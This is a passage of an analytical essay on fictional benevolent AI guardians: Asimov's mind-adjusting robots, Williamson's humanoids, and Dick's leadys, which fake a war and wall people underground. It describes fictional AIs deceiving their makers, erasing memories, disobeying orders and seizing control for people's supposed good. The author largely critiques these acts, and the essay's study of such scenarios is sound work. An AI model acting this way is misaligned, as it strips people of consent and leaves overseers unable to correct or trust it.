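Giskard turns out to be right about the empire because Asimov had already written books set in it, but Giskard could not have known that. Emigration was already under way before he acted, and he had long encouraged it. According to the Asimov Fandom wiki's *R. Giskard Reventlov*, he had reprogrammed some of Earth's robots to make officials there more favourable to colonisation. He could have stopped both men and carried on as before. If the settlements had then stagnated, he or Daneel could have tried something else, whereas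 nobody could make the planet safe again after the device had taken effect.

Asimov had also described what happened to the people who stayed. In *Pebble in the Sky* (1950), set thousands of years later, they live on the patches of land that are still safe, and the law requires them to be put to death at sixty because the planet can't support more people. Asimov originally implied that a nuclear war had made Earth radioactive. By changing the cause in 1985, he made a well-meaning robot partly responsible for these conditions. The winners are the quadrillions of people in the later empire, most of whom would never have been born if Giskard had chosen differently. To weigh their lives against the losses on Earth, Giskard would have needed to know whether bringing more people into existence can make up for harm to those who already exist, which philosophers still dispute.

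### Small adjustments to minds

Giskard can sense emotions and strengthen or weaken them, so he can influence people without arguing, paying or threatening. Altering a mind can damage it, and the First Law counts that damage as harm, so he prefers to make slight changes and to strengthen existing feelings instead of creating new ones. For example, a man who is half inclined to support emigration becomes somewhat keener, and has no reason to suspect anything because he recognises the feeling as his own.

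This limit is less strict than it sounds, because it applies only to what Giskard does to each mind. Suppose a council of 101 members votes on whether to pay for emigration, and each member is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others. The measure has an even chance of passing. If Giskard slightly raises each member's chance of voting yes, from 50 to 60 per cent, it will pass about 98 times in 100. If fifty members firmly support the measure and fifty firmly oppose it, he can decide the outcome for everyone the council represents by slightly adjusting the remaining member on a day when she is wavering.

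The limit protects people who have made up their minds. If sixty members were firmly opposed, slightly strengthening existing sympathies would not pass the measure, because too few members would have any. The limit protects undecided people much less, and a guardian that can choose whom to adjust and when will naturally look for them.

Giskard also goes beyond the limit when he thinks he must. When Vasilia works out that he can read minds, he makes her forget it. He does the same to Mandamus, and what he does to Amadiro is substantial. Clarke explains that the Laws allow a robot to erase such knowledge because people would be alarmed to learn that a robot could read their minds, and alarm is a harm the robot may prevent. Calvin defended the Machines' silence in much the same way, but they could only withhold an answer, while Giskard can erase what people have found out for themselves.

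Clarke describes the humans in *Robots and Empire* as more like the robots' playthings than central characters. The robots eventually conclude that choosing between groups of humans is not enough and that "we must be able to shape". A guardian that can shape people can change what they want as well as what they do, so their later approval is poor evidence that it was right.

### A science for predicting humanity

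After Giskard is gone, Daneel still lacks a forecast of humanity's future. He tries to get one in *Prelude to Foundation* (1988), which takes place thousands of years later on Trantor, the capital of the Galactic Empire. A young mathematician, Hari Seldon, has shown that psychohistory, the science of predicting the behaviour of very large populations, is possible in theory, but he doubts that anyone could ever do it in practice. A journalist named Chetter Hummin warns Seldon that the Emperor's chief minister, Eto Demerzel, wants to seize him for his own purposes. Hummin hides Seldon in one part of Trantor after another and urges him to develop the theory.

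At the end Seldon works out that Demerzel, whom he has been fleeing, and Hummin, who helped him flee, are both Daneel. Seldon does the mathematics himself, but Daneel has arranged the circumstances that made him want to. Daneel steers him with information, through other people and, to some extent, with a power over emotions that makes people unusually ready to do what Hummin asks.

Psychohistory would supply the missing forecast, but the people whose future is at stake couldn't check it without spoiling it. Its predictions hold only if the population doesn't know them, since people who know what they are predicted to do may do something else. It also assumes that humans are the only intelligent species around. And because it predicts the behavior of masses of people, a single exceptional individual can make its predictions fail. In one of Asimov's earlier stories, "The Mule", a mutant who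 can change people's emotions conquers the Foundation, the community that Seldon set up to shorten the dark age after the Empire's fall. Daneel has the same kind of power as the Mule, and Seldon's equations don't account for him.

A hidden Second Foundation, whose members can also influence minds, keeps the first one on course, and Daneel is the secret guardian behind both. Käkelä, whose doctoral research dealt with guardianship in Asimov's fiction, finds that Asimov's power elites often turn out to be under the control of "even more concealed power elites". In *Lectio praecursoria*, Käkelä (2017) adds that Asimov acknowledges in his stories the resentment that managing a society causes, but that his answer is often to keep the managers hidden rather than to call for democracy.

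### The man who chooses for the Galaxy

In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), the last of the novels in the order of events, Golan Trevize, a politician from the Foundation, finds Daneel on the Moon and asks how a robot can tell what injures humanity as a whole. Daneel admits that in practice "we could never decide". Psychohistory was one attempt to solve the problem. The other was Gaia, a planet whose inhabitants share one mind, which Daneel wants to expand into a Galaxy-wide mind called Galaxia. This would answer Vasilia's objection that humanity is an abstraction. Humanity would become a single being, and a robot can see whether it is injuring a single being, so robots could apply the Zeroth Law.

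Daneel leaves the final decision to a human. In *Foundation's Edge* (1982), the inhabitants of Gaia bring Trevize to their planet because he has an unusual gift for reaching the right decision from too little information, and they leave his mind untouched to preserve it. He must choose between rule by the Foundation's weapons, rule by the Second Foundation's mental powers, and Galaxia. Gaia lives by a version of the First Law, which forbids it to harm life or allow life to come to harm, and all three options would harm somebody. Giskard's death shows what such a choice can do to a robot, so a guardian bound by the Laws has good reason to pass it to someone who isn't.

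Trevize alone chooses Galaxia for the whole Galaxy, though the idea makes him uncomfortable. In *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, Reger (2025) writes that meeting Daneel eases his worries, and he concludes that only a united Galaxy could resist invaders from another one. His mind seems to have been free when he chose, but Daneel had drawn up the options and spent thousands of years preparing one of them.

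Reger defends Galaxia by arguing that it could unite humanity without a despot. Empires put some people in command of others, whereas the members of Gaia share a common mind but keep their individual awareness. Asimov favoured large governments, and wrote in a 1987 editorial that if someone had to govern him, he preferred a distant bureaucrat to the neighbourhood bully. People who joined Galaxia willingly might well find it better than either. It is harder to justify for people who would refuse, because the shared mind would presumably remove their reasons for refusing once they had joined.

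Daneel is still making trade-offs at the end. His brain is wearing out after some twenty thousand years, so he plans to merge it with that of Fallom, a child travelling with Trevize, to gain the time he needs to complete Galaxia.

### Robots who reject the law

Asimov died in 1992 without taking the story further. In 1995, three other novelists signed an agreement with his estate and the publisher HarperCollins to write new novels in the series (Bear, Benford and Brin, 1997, *Building on Isaac Asimov's Foundation*). Gregory Benford's *Foundation's Fear* (1997) came first, followed by Greg Bear's *Foundation and Chaos* (1998) and David Brin's *Foundation's Triumph* (1999). In these books, robots called Calvinians oppose Daneel. They accept only the original Three Laws and regard the Zeroth Law as an error that lets a robot excuse almost anything. They are named after Susan Calvin, although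 she was the first to argue for the wider law.

The Calvinians have a serious point, because a robot that obeys only the Three Laws can be wrong about who is in danger, but it can't decide to sacrifice a planet. Clarke argues that in a democracy even the most senior authority must be open to review by another. Daneel interprets the Zeroth Law, makes the forecast and judges the result himself. Bear, in his essay *All the Robots and Isaac Asimov*, calls him "a sort of one-robot Illuminati", but also a tragic figure. Bear thinks that a law so open to interpretation requires a robot to have something like a conscience, and that Daneel would hardly welcome the burden.

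In Daneel's defense, keeping to the First Law might have forced him and Giskard to leave Amadiro unharmed and let the people of Earth die. The sequels strengthen his case by adding "chaos worlds", planets where a surge of invention and freedom ends in social collapse. If that danger is real, keeping the Empire calm and rather dull protects people from something worse, and telling them why could bring on the chaos he fears. Brin lets him win much of the argument. In a passage at the head of Switzer's review, *Foundation's Triumph*, Dors Venabili, the robot who guarded Seldon and became his wife, thinks the Calvinians were wrong to reject the Zeroth Law. But she is upset to learn that Giskard and Daneel acted on it without consulting any humans.

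The people of Earth would surely have refused if Giskard had asked them to give up their planet. He had only moments to decide, but Daneel has since had thousands of years to ask people, and in the sequels he still deceives even Seldon. A review by NESFA, the New England Science Fiction Association, argues that Daneel looks for the safest path for humanity instead of the best one, and that the Laws prevent him from telling the two apart. That objection would hold even if all his forecasts were correct. A law against harm gives a robot a reason to avoid disasters but no comparable reason to let people take risks for something they want. On his blog, Brin compares Daneel's robots to the eunuchs who ran the Chinese empire, sterile and loyal but "relentlessly manipulative".

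Late in Brin's novel, according to Asimov Reviews, one group of robots kidnaps Seldon and offers to send him five hundred years into the future, to the moment when Daneel reveals his real plan for humanity. They want a human to judge the plan and have the final say.

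## Williamson's humanoids: service that ends in supervision

The humanoids in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947) open a shop and post their directive on a sign: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". Daneel, by contrast, works in disguise for thousands of years, and the Machines never admit to having a plan.

The shop is in Two Rivers, a small town on one of the many planets that people have settled. Underhill, who sells androids, notices it on his way home. His androids are big, clumsy machines that can do little beyond routine work. The one in his kitchen clears away an uneaten dinner, and he has to tell it slowly, at the right pitch, to set the table again. The humanoid that meets him in the shop is small, quick and graceful. It knows his name, does its own selling, and tells him that humanoids have already eliminated unhappiness on many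 other planets.

The next morning another humanoid is waiting in Underhill's office. In a sense it is the same one, because a single brain on a planet called Wing IV controls every unit, and whatever one of them learns, all of them know. It learned his name by reading the business cards inside his case. Underhill cannot avoid it by dealing with someone else, as he could with a salesman he distrusted in an ordinary town. Before the day is over, he will meet the same brain as a shop assistant, a delivery crew and a traffic policeman.

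### Ruin in one working day

The humanoids ruin Underhill in about a day without using force. They start by offering free trials. Their booklet shows a woman stooping over a stove and then relaxing while a humanoid serves her, and the order form on the last page asks for no money. When Underhill throws the booklet down, a humanoid picks it up, says it is time to discuss liquidating his business, and adds that it will offer his wife a trial too.

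In Underhill's office, the humanoid gives him a contract that it calls an assignment. He would hand over his property to the Humanoid Institute, and in exchange the humanoids would serve him. When he asks what kind of blackmail this is, the humanoid replies that its kind are "incapable of any crime" and that the paper is a legal formality. When he refuses to give up his business, it tells him, "You have no choice, really." It invites him to consult his own lawyer and mentions that the Institute is sending the local bank a statement of its assets and a deposit to cover its obligations in the town.

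Underhill goes out for a bicarbonate of soda, and a humanoid serves him. One of his three travelling salesmen phones to quit, because his new humanoid says he doesn't have to work any more. A customer wants her money back for an android she bought the week before. She admits it does everything the guarantee promised, but she has now seen a humanoid. Then the bank's cashier, impressed by the Institute's deposit, refuses Underhill a small loan and threatens him with bankruptcy if he can't pay his debts as they fall due. Late in the afternoon, humanoids deliver a consignment of androids he has little hope of selling. They have the truck because its owners have already signed.

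On the way home he drives through a stop light, and the officer who catches up with him is a humanoid. It explains that the humanoids are "aiding the police department, temporarily", and that nobody will need a police force once they supervise every human being completely.

Most of these blows come from people making reasonable decisions. A cashier should be wary of lending to a man whose competitor has a far better product and gives it away on trial. Underhill's firm had been precarious for years, and any rival with as good a machine might have put it out of business. The laws of Two Rivers presumably forbid means such as theft, fraud and violence, which the humanoids have not needed so far.

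Underhill calls the contract blackmail, but the word doesn't quite fit. A blackmailer threatens to harm his victim if the victim refuses. The humanoids will destroy the android trade whether or not Underhill signs, and they offer to look after him afterward. The contract leaves him better off than bankruptcy would, but he faces bankruptcy only because the humanoids arrived, so they have made it unbearable to refuse their own offer.

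### How everyone can sign and most can regret it

The humanoid predicts that the free trials will make most people glad to sign. It may be right, and the salesman who quits sounds pleased enough, but a whole town can also sign without wanting the result.

Suppose a hundred people in Two Rivers run businesses. Ninety-nine would rather the whole town kept trading than the whole town signed, but each needs some of the others as suppliers, customers or lenders. The first trader signs at once because he is tired of work. The second would keep trading if everybody else did, but signs once one trader has. The third signs once two have, and so on up to the hundredth, who would keep trading as long as one other trader remained. Each signature therefore leads to the next until all hundred have signed. Ninety-nine of them end up with the outcome they liked less, though nobody has lied to them.

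If the town had voted before the first trial, ninety-nine traders would have voted to keep trading. The humanoids instead ask one person at a time, and each answer changes the next person's options. Ordinary inventions spread the same way. People who loved horses had to buy cars once the stables closed, but they could still pass traffic laws or run a riding school at the weekend. When the last trader in Two Rivers has signed, the humanoids own the shops, supply the police and control the credit, and nobody is left who could reverse the decision.

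### Where the subtlety ends

The booklet shows pictures of leisure but doesn't mention what the humanoids forbid. William H. Stoddard, who writes essays about science fiction and politics, describes the prohibitions in *Perfect Servants* (2006). The humanoids stop Underhill's wife, Aurora, from cooking because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces. They won't let her drive in the country because human drivers sometimes have accidents. They also keep her from reading novels, which are about unhappy people in dangerous situations.

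On the first day, the humanoid at the stop light only asks Underhill to drive safely and tells him that its function is not to punish anyone. The humanoids need to persuade people while people can still go elsewhere. Once people no longer can, the humanoids can forbid things and supervise people openly instead of steering them.

The humanoids operate on the brains of people who still resist, removing the wish to rebel and the memory of having rebelled. The story shows this happening to Sledge, a sick old man who rents the apartment over the garage from Aurora. He turns out to be the humanoids' inventor and has spent nearly fifty years running from them. He and Underhill secretly build a device in the apartment to stop them with a beam aimed at Wing IV, but it doesn't work.

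According to Writing Atlas's plot summary of *With Folded Hands*, Sledge's health is failing, and the humanoids make him accept their help before they will give him the medical care he urgently needs. When Underhill visits him in hospital, he is healthier and content, and remembers nothing of his past. The humanoids say a brain tumour had given him the delusion that he was their creator. Underhill lets a humanoid drive him home. He accepts its service and hides his misery, which the humanoids would treat as a condition to be cured.

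Asimov's Machines conceal their steering by refusing to answer, while the humanoids conceal theirs by altering the witness, Sledge, who then sincerely repeats their version of events. They might still say that they have committed no crime. On the first day, one of them told Underhill that humanoids cannot injure a human being "unless to prevent greater injury to another". Sledge was trying to deprive whole planets of their protection, so the exception easily covers him. Humanoids have also replaced the town's police, so nobody could bring a charge.

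### A directive nobody can alter

On Wing IV, Sledge discovered rhodomagnetics, a fictional counterpart of magnetism that involves rhodium, ruthenium and palladium instead of iron, nickel and cobalt. Other people used the discovery to make weapons, and the war that followed destroyed his planet. To make amends, he designed the humanoids to protect people from such disasters. He also made them impossible for humans to exploit, so that no general or dictator could turn them into another weapon, but this meant that he couldn't change them either.

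An instruction to obey would normally limit the damage from such a mistake, because people could order the machines to stop. But Williamson's directive, unlike Asimov's Laws, lists its verbs without ranking them, so the humanoids have to rank them when somebody gives a risky order. If Aurora asks to be left alone with a kitchen knife, a humanoid cannot both obey her and guard her from the knife, and it always guards her. Stoddard says this overriding duty of protection authorises the humanoids to take away all meaningful freedom of choice.

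Sledge could hardly have put obedience ahead of protection. Anyone could then have ordered the humanoids to fight, and he would have supplied soldiers for the next war. Because protection comes first, the humanoids can't serve an aggressor, but they also can't leave when people no longer want them. They obey only orders that carry no risk. Almost everything people do carries some risk, and the directive, like Asimov's First Law, doesn't exempt small dangers.

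In "Little Lost Robot", the government could get robots with a shorter First Law when the full one became a nuisance, but Sledge left no one able to change his humanoids' directive. Goertzel's imagined AI Nanny has to cede control within 200 years, while Sledge's directive has no expiry date. He could have allowed an amendment if nine-tenths of the people on a planet asked for it. His reason for not doing so deserves some respect, since someone who wanted to misuse the machines could exploit any procedure for changing the directive, and he had seen what such people could do. But he guarded only against other people's mistakes and left no way to correct his own.

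### The amendment in *The Humanoids*

In the sequel, *The Humanoids* (1949), a group of rebels tries to do what Sledge made impossible. It is set about ninety years later on another planet, where the scientist Clay Forester is working on a rhodomagnetic weapon for use against hostile neighbours. The humanoids have already infiltrated his world, and the president's trusted military aide turns out to be one of them. They promise to end all war, and soon they forbid tobacco, alcohol and Forester's research.

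Monsen (2007) explains that in *The Humanoids*, people who remain unhappy get euphoride, a drug that reduces them to the mental state of children. Forester's wife gets it after she complains of boredom. This is almost the same as Arbital's example of a machine that tries to make people happy and ends up giving them heroin. The science fiction writer Frederik Pohl reported in the 1970s that Marvin Minsky, the founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, considered *The Humanoids* the best nontechnical account yet of how real artificial intelligence was likely to operate.

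The rebels plan to break into the brain on Wing IV and add a sentence to the directive. Under the new wording, a humanoid could not serve or defend a man except at his own command, or restrain him against his will, "for men must be free". This is a fairly strict non-interference constraint. Aurora would be free to cook and drive, and no humanoid could operate on Sledge unless he asked.

But the rebels' sentence would not have helped Underhill's business. It forbids the supervision at the end of the story but still allows the persuasion at the beginning. The people of Two Rivers would still have sent in the order forms, and the deposit would still have impressed the bank. A humanoid that may serve only on command has good reason to get people to command it, and free trials are a good way to do that.

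It would also leave the humanoids unable to prevent some serious harms. A humanoid that cannot restrain a man against his will cannot hold back a murderer or stop an army, even if the victims are begging for help. A toddler walking towards a river has given it no command to act on. The rebels could have written exceptions for such cases, but each would have reopened the question of which dangers are serious enough to override someone's wishes, which Sledge answered so badly in his directive.

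### What the converted man's approval is worth

The rebels fail. The humanoids capture Forester and alter his mind, and he wakes thirty years later with no wish to resist. The inventor, whom this novel calls Mansfield, has meanwhile explained to him in a kindly way why the humanoids are right.

Critics have disagreed about whether Williamson agrees with Mansfield. The SF Encyclopedia lists *The Humanoids* among stories arguing that robots could be a great asset to human life, and holds that its ending "decisively overturned the moral" of "With Folded Hands". Kirkus Reviews likewise finds the novel more hopeful than the earlier story. Monsen calls the ending depressingly ambiguous and compares it with that of Orwell's *1984*, in which the hero finally loves the dictator he had fought. Stoddard thinks the approval could be sincere or grimly ironic.

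In a mid-1980s interview, published as *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson said he had wanted a tragic ending, seen through the eyes of people brainwashed into thinking they were happy. In his original plan, the humanoids would learn mind powers and use them on everybody. The editor John W. Campbell, who was interested in telepathy, had persuaded him to include such powers in the book and wanted people to defeat the humanoids with them. Williamson found the result ambiguous and unsatisfactory. He saw reviews in about fifty newspapers, and no two reviewers read the ending the same way.

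The confusion is understandable, because a man whose mind the humanoids have altered to make him approve of them will describe a paradise whether or not he lives in one. The best support for the hopeful reading comes from Frank Ironsmith, a mathematician who accepts the humanoids without any drug or operation. But the humanoids exempt him from their restrictions, so he doesn't live under the conditions he approves of. In a third book, *The Humanoid Touch* (1980), Williamson tried to work out an alternative to the ending of the second.

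### The crib and the bomb

Williamson told McCaffery that he wrote "With Folded Hands" immediately after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had just begun to haunt people's imaginations. He had come to feel that inventions made with the best intentions might have disastrous consequences in the long run. He had also put aside a fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion could endure radiation and temperatures that would kill a man. From it he took the idea that people are in many ways inferior to their machines. In his notes, he gave the new story's theme as the perfect machine proving perfectly destructive.

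He noticed another source only much later. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of Sonora, Mexico, in a house with curtains for doors. His mother was afraid of kidnappers, bears and mountain lions, and of the scorpions that crawled on the mud floor. His father built a crib to keep him off the floor, and his mother left him in it too long. Williamson called it a psychological prison, made worse because he could not hate the people who had put him there. The experience gave him "a deep seated distrust of benevolent protection", and he believed this feeling governed both stories.

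Williamson didn't claim that his mother was foolish, since the scorpions were real and could have killed a baby. The crib did harm because she kept him in it after he was ready to crawl. Parents usually notice this eventually, or the child climbs out. The humanoids' directive makes no allowance for anyone growing up, and they never get too tired to enforce it.

### A defence of liberty

In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, Stoddard finds the same basic assumptions in the directive and Asimov's Three Laws. Even self-preservation is implied, since a humanoid that let someone destroy it could not serve or guard anybody. He observes that Williamson looked at Asimov's benevolent robots from another angle instead of going back to the old tale of the hostile robot monster. Stoddard wrote this appreciation for the Libertarian Futurist Society, which put the story in its Hall of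 Fame in 2018.

In the earlier essay, Stoddard reads both authors politically. Governments had taken on a much larger role in economic and daily life in the first half of the twentieth century, and liberals and conservatives disagreed about whether this was a service or a threat. In his reading, Asimov's Machines make a planned economy work. In Two Rivers, a bank that the humanoids control seizes Underhill's assets, and in the end a single organisation owns everything. Stoddard points out that this is the role of the state in the classical socialist programme. The novel supports this reading, since one opponent of the humanoids speaks for "the worth and the dignity and the rights of each individual".

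The analogy fits the end of the takeover better than its beginning. A socialist government takes over firms by law, while the Humanoid Institute advertises, offers free samples and has excellent credit, and Underhill loses his customers because he sells an inferior product. A reader who worries about monopolies could just as well see the Institute as a corporation that buys a town. Williamson seems to object to a single protector that nobody can dismiss, whether it is a state or a company.

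Monsen reports that Williamson voted Libertarian in the 1990s. But Williamson also told McCaffery that people cannot exist alone, that total freedom can be as destructive as total control, and that Western society had exaggerated the freedom of the individual. He would probably have accepted some protection, as long as people could argue about how much.

### What the humanoids give, and what a signature gives up

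There is a good case for the humanoids, which end war, poverty and crime and at first take away nothing that most people would miss. Wing IV is a ruin because nothing like them was there to protect it. Forester's world has a superweapon and enemies to use it on, so people there might sensibly prefer a life without tobacco or dangerous research to a fair chance of being killed. The humanoids treat Two Rivers the same way, though the case for them is weaker there, since the worst trouble anyone has on the day they open for business is an overdue loan.

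The humanoids' claim to have eliminated unhappiness elsewhere is poor evidence, since they drug or operate on the unhappy. Even so, some of the happiness is surely real. The woman in the booklet who trades a typewriter for a beach would probably be delighted, at least at first.

Even if everybody had signed willingly, with a full list of the prohibitions in front of them, they would still have given up the power to change their minds. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery, because we leave people's choices alone out of respect for their freedom, and this choice would end it. The same question arises in a stranger form with CelestAI, which needs a person's consent before it uploads them. Some people never sign at all. Underhill's children are ten and eleven, and any children they have will be born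 into a contract that nobody can cancel.

Underhill would lose smaller things too. He doesn't much like selling androids. As a boy he wanted to build power plants, and he took over the agency only because his father-in-law drank. But he enjoys working with his hands, and on the evening he first sees the humanoids he whistles while he mends the sagging screen on the kitchen door. When he comes home the next evening, a humanoid opens that door for him and reaches for his hat, but he won't let go of it.

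## Philip K. Dick's "The Defenders": robots that fake a war to end it

The robots in Dick's *The Defenders* rarely meet the people they control, whereas Williamson's humanoids have to follow people around all day to control them. Dick's humans live deep underground and stay there because of what the robots tell them about the surface. *Galaxy Science Fiction* published the story in January 1953. Nobody appears to have renewed its American copyright, and Project Gutenberg has offered the text free since 2009.

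The story begins eight years into an atomic war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both populations moved into shelters as the first bombs fell and left the fighting to robots called leadys, which radiation doesn't harm. Don Taylor, who helps plan American weapons production, lives under an artificial sun, eats synthetic food and can be fined if the bed is unmade at inspection. He reads with satisfaction that a huge bomb has hit Moscow. Factories around him run day and night and send weapons to the surface through vast tunnels called Tubes.

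The war ended as soon as the people went below, when the leadys on both sides stopped fighting. They destroy each weapon as it arrives, and they have repaired the bomb damage and kept the streets, gardens and water mains in order for the owners' return.

### What people underground can check

The leadys supply all the evidence of the war that people below receive, including newspapers, films, air samples and video calls with headquarters on the surface. Every so often an A-class leady, the most advanced type, comes down to report in person, its metal body dented and charred. Franks, a commander in Internal Security, complains that his side has to take everything secondhand.

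The leadys forge the evidence carefully. In one building, a large staff produces the news, and two of them photograph a tabletop model of San Francisco with its bridge in ruins. Taylor's wife, Mary, has seen the pictures and can't bear to look at any more. The staff also make every item consistent with the others, so an analyst underground would find that a film matched a written report.

Safety precautions help to protect the lie. Workers normally decontaminate a leady before it goes among people, so nobody is surprised if it isn't radioactive afterwards. When Security wants to send one straight back up, officers question it from behind a lead wall, which also keeps them from noticing that it isn't radioactive. Fear also helps, as when Mary begs Taylor not to bring her anything from near the surface.

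The leadys steer people by controlling what they can observe, without changing what anyone wants. For eight years they hardly need to confine anyone by force. Mary would presumably go home to the surface tomorrow if she thought she could live there, but she believes that going up means death, so she chooses to stay below, which is sensible given what she knows. Asimov's Machines refused to explain themselves, whereas the leadys will answer any question about the faked war in as much detail as people like.

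### How the hoax fails

Franks becomes suspicious when an A-class leady comes down to describe a new Soviet mine and turns out not to be radioactive. He has another one sent down and asks whether a few people in lead-lined suits could survive on the surface. The leady doubts it, says the radiation is everywhere, and invites him to check the air samples and decide for himself. Franks then passes it a metal plate that short-circuits it, and soldiers run a radiation counter over its body and find it "as cold as a long winter evening".

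A little arithmetic shows why two cold robots can outweigh eight years of film. Suppose Franks had begun by giving a 1 per cent chance to the idea that the leadys were inventing the war. Competent forgers produce the same films as honest reporters, so a thousand more films would leave his estimate at 1 per cent. Now suppose that an honest leady, fresh from a radioactive battlefield, would turn up cold one time in a hundred through some accident of shelter, while a lying one would always be cold. Each cold leady then multiplies the odds of a hoax by a hundred:

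(1 / 99) × 100 × 100 ≈ 101

The first cold leady brings Franks's estimate to about 50 per cent, and the second brings it to about 99. The second would count for much less if both robots had been working in the same shelter. Franks admits that the finding may be an accident, so he decides to go and look.

Franks plans to take Taylor and Moss, an older colleague of Taylor's, to the surface. Before they can leave, a news bulletin reports an enormous Soviet attack and orders everyone to the factories. Moss is sure the report is fake and meant to keep them from going. Franks uses it as his excuse for the trip, arguing that such a serious attack calls for a visit in person, and he forbids anyone to signal ahead.

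At the top of the Tube, the leadys tell the three men that their suits will protect them for at most fifty minutes. When the men won't leave, about a dozen leadys surround them and march them back to the lift, which arrives carrying twelve armed soldiers. The leadys' leader says they could still send everybody back by force, but that doing so would be absurd, partly because of the restrictions on them "regarding human life". The frightened soldiers open fire and destroy many leadys, which don't shoot back. The survivors obey Franks's order to take the party outside, where a rooster crows and the rising sun lights a valley of trees and farmhouses.

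### The leadys' theory of hatred

An A-class leady explains that before the robots could carry on the war, they had to work out its purpose. They found none, except perhaps satisfying a human need. In their view, an ageing culture splits between people who want to replace it and people who want to keep it. This conflict could destroy the culture's traditions entirely, so the culture survives by turning its hatred on outsiders, which leads to war. Over time, the warring groups have grown from families and tribes to nations and finally to two halves of the world. One more step would unite everybody and leave no outsiders to hate.

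The leadys conclude that this is the last war, and that people must get through it without fighting it. Over eight years they have watched tiredness and boredom slowly replace hatred and fear. They say that if people learned the truth before that process was complete, they would want to start fighting again.

Franks almost immediately proves the leadys right about himself. He takes Moss and Taylor out of earshot and tells them the Soviets must have been tricked too. He assumes the Soviets still believe in the war, which would give the Americans an advantage, and he thinks a hundred senior men could take back control of the surface. Then he tells the leadys he must report below so his government can study the matter.

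A row of leadys is blocking the Tube. Franks touches his gun and orders them to move. After a long pause the A-class leady replies, "As you wish," and they step aside. Behind them the Tube is a solid mass of cooling metal. The leadys had ordered it sealed as soon as the whole party was on the surface, using heat bombs they had placed in every Tube for such an emergency. It will take people months to dig out. The Soviets discovered the hoax some months earlier, and the leadys have sealed every new tunnel the Soviets have dug.

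### Which orders the leadys obey

The leadys can claim to have mostly kept the rule against harming people, though one of them steps on Taylor's arm during the fight, and the story doesn't say what happened to the soldiers stationed just below the heat bombs. The leadys also accept a duty to obey, and they carry out most of the orders that Franks gives them face to face. When he tells them to get out of the way, they say "As you wish" and move, but this doesn't help him because they have already made sure that he can't use the Tube.

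The robots disobey nearly all the orders that matter. Humans built them to fight the war, but they stopped fighting and destroyed the weapons they were supposed to use. When the military asks for a detailed report on the Soviet mine, they make one up. When Franks says he is staying on the surface, they try to remove him for his own good.

The leadys only half fit the pattern of a guardian that keeps to its rule. The rule against harming people shapes their methods much as the idea of the nearest unblocked strategy would predict. Because they can't hurt the people who want to resume the war, they lie to them, then bluff, and finally wall them in, imprisoning millions without violence. But they break the order to fight outright, rather than through a loophole, and hide that they have done so.

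The robots' best defence is that they served the purpose of the order to fight. If people needed the war only as an outlet for hatred, a fake war could meet that need without the casualties. This defence would be more convincing if the robots had reported their finding to the people who gave the order. Instead, they decided for themselves what their makers really wanted and deceived them, so the makers couldn't disagree.

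It is odd that anybody built robot soldiers that couldn't kill people. A reviewer of "The Defenders" at SFF Remembrance wonders what such robots were good for, except perhaps fighting other robots, and whether the rule against killing protects only people on the robots' own side. Dick doesn't say. With everyone underground, the leadys could probably have gone on wrecking empty cities without breaking the rule, and they never cite it as their reason for stopping.

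### Whether the outcome justifies the lie

Paul Brians accepts the leadys' judgement, calling the robots "wiser than humans" in *Nuclear Holocausts*, his bibliography of atomic war fiction. SFF Remembrance compares them to a benevolent dictatorship and objects that the happy ending takes their good intentions for granted. Dick seems to have known that the ending had critics. In his story "Waterspider" (1963), a character named after the science fiction writer Poul Anderson says that he liked "The Defenders" except for the way it ended.

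Even so, there are good reasons to defend the leadys. In the first weeks of the war, the Taylors saw a hospital train unloading wounded people whose faces were partly gone. By stopping the war, the leadys may have saved civilisation. If they had announced the peace at once, Franks and men like him on both sides would probably have tried to restart the war. Many people who hate being lied to would accept a lie that prevented this, at least for the first few months.

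Eight years of deception are harder to justify. People spent them underground, working themselves to exhaustion to build weapons that the leadys scrapped on arrival, and children grew up without seeing the sky. Aaron Barlow argues in *Reality, Religion, and Politics in the Fiction of Philip K. Dick* that for Dick, deception always involves power, because the deceiver wants to change his position relative to the deceived. He also finds Dick asking when acting in other people's interest starts to infringe their rights. The leadys decide when people are ready for the truth, and they can treat fury about the hoax as a sign that people aren't ready.

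The leadys could also be wrong about how hatred fades. Taylor is pleased because they told him that Moscow had been bombed. If people need to vent their hatred, such news may help them use it up. But if news of enemy attacks sustains hatred, the leadys have been prolonging it for eight years, and people grew tired of the war in spite of them. Either theory would predict the weariness that the leadys observed.

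The soldiers on the hillside also don't fit the theory well. Franks starts planning a new war within minutes of learning the truth, but most of his men take off their helmets and gaze at the hills. Later, while he proposes shooting up the warehouse, they wander outside again, and a few climb down towards the valley. They opened fire on the leadys only that morning, so they have had no time to outgrow anything. Perhaps seeing an undamaged country would have done in a day what the leadys expected to take years, at least for soldiers who weren't running the war.

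The leadys' ability to seal the Tubes also casts doubt on their need to fake the war. They could have stopped the fighting, told everyone the truth and kept people shut in until they calmed down. The leadys might answer that people who know they are prisoners keep digging, as the Soviets did, while those who think they are sheltering stay put and spend their energy on something else. That is a real advantage, but it comes partly from nobody resisting the leadys or asking them to justify themselves.

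The story would need independent evidence to show that the leadys judged rightly. The leadys could have told the truth to one American and one Soviet shelter in the third year, and Dick could have shown whether the people there went back to war. He could also have given the leadys a test of readiness, fixed in advance, that obliged them to open the Tubes once people passed it. Instead, we have the leadys' theory, Franks's bad behaviour and the first friendly conversation between some Americans and four Russians. These men can't get home, and the leadys have told the Americans that there is no food for them. The two groups agree to share a village and are soon talking about the conquest of space. It is a hopeful start, but they don't have much choice, and almost everyone else is still underground.

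A good result wouldn't show the people below whether the robots were benevolent either, because they would see the same things if the robots were selfish. Dick reused the plot in his novel *The Penultimate Truth* (1964), in which the war is over but people in underground shelters go on building robots for it. This time a ruling minority of humans keeps up the hoax while living on large private estates on the surface. Like the Taylors, the people underground work to supply the war, and they get much the same reports of destruction.

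Taylor decides Mary will be able to join him before long and boards an aircraft with the others. She had told him he would never come back, and the last news she heard from the surface was of an enormous Soviet attack.

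## Iain M. Banks's Culture: persuasion, blackmail and the option to leave people alone

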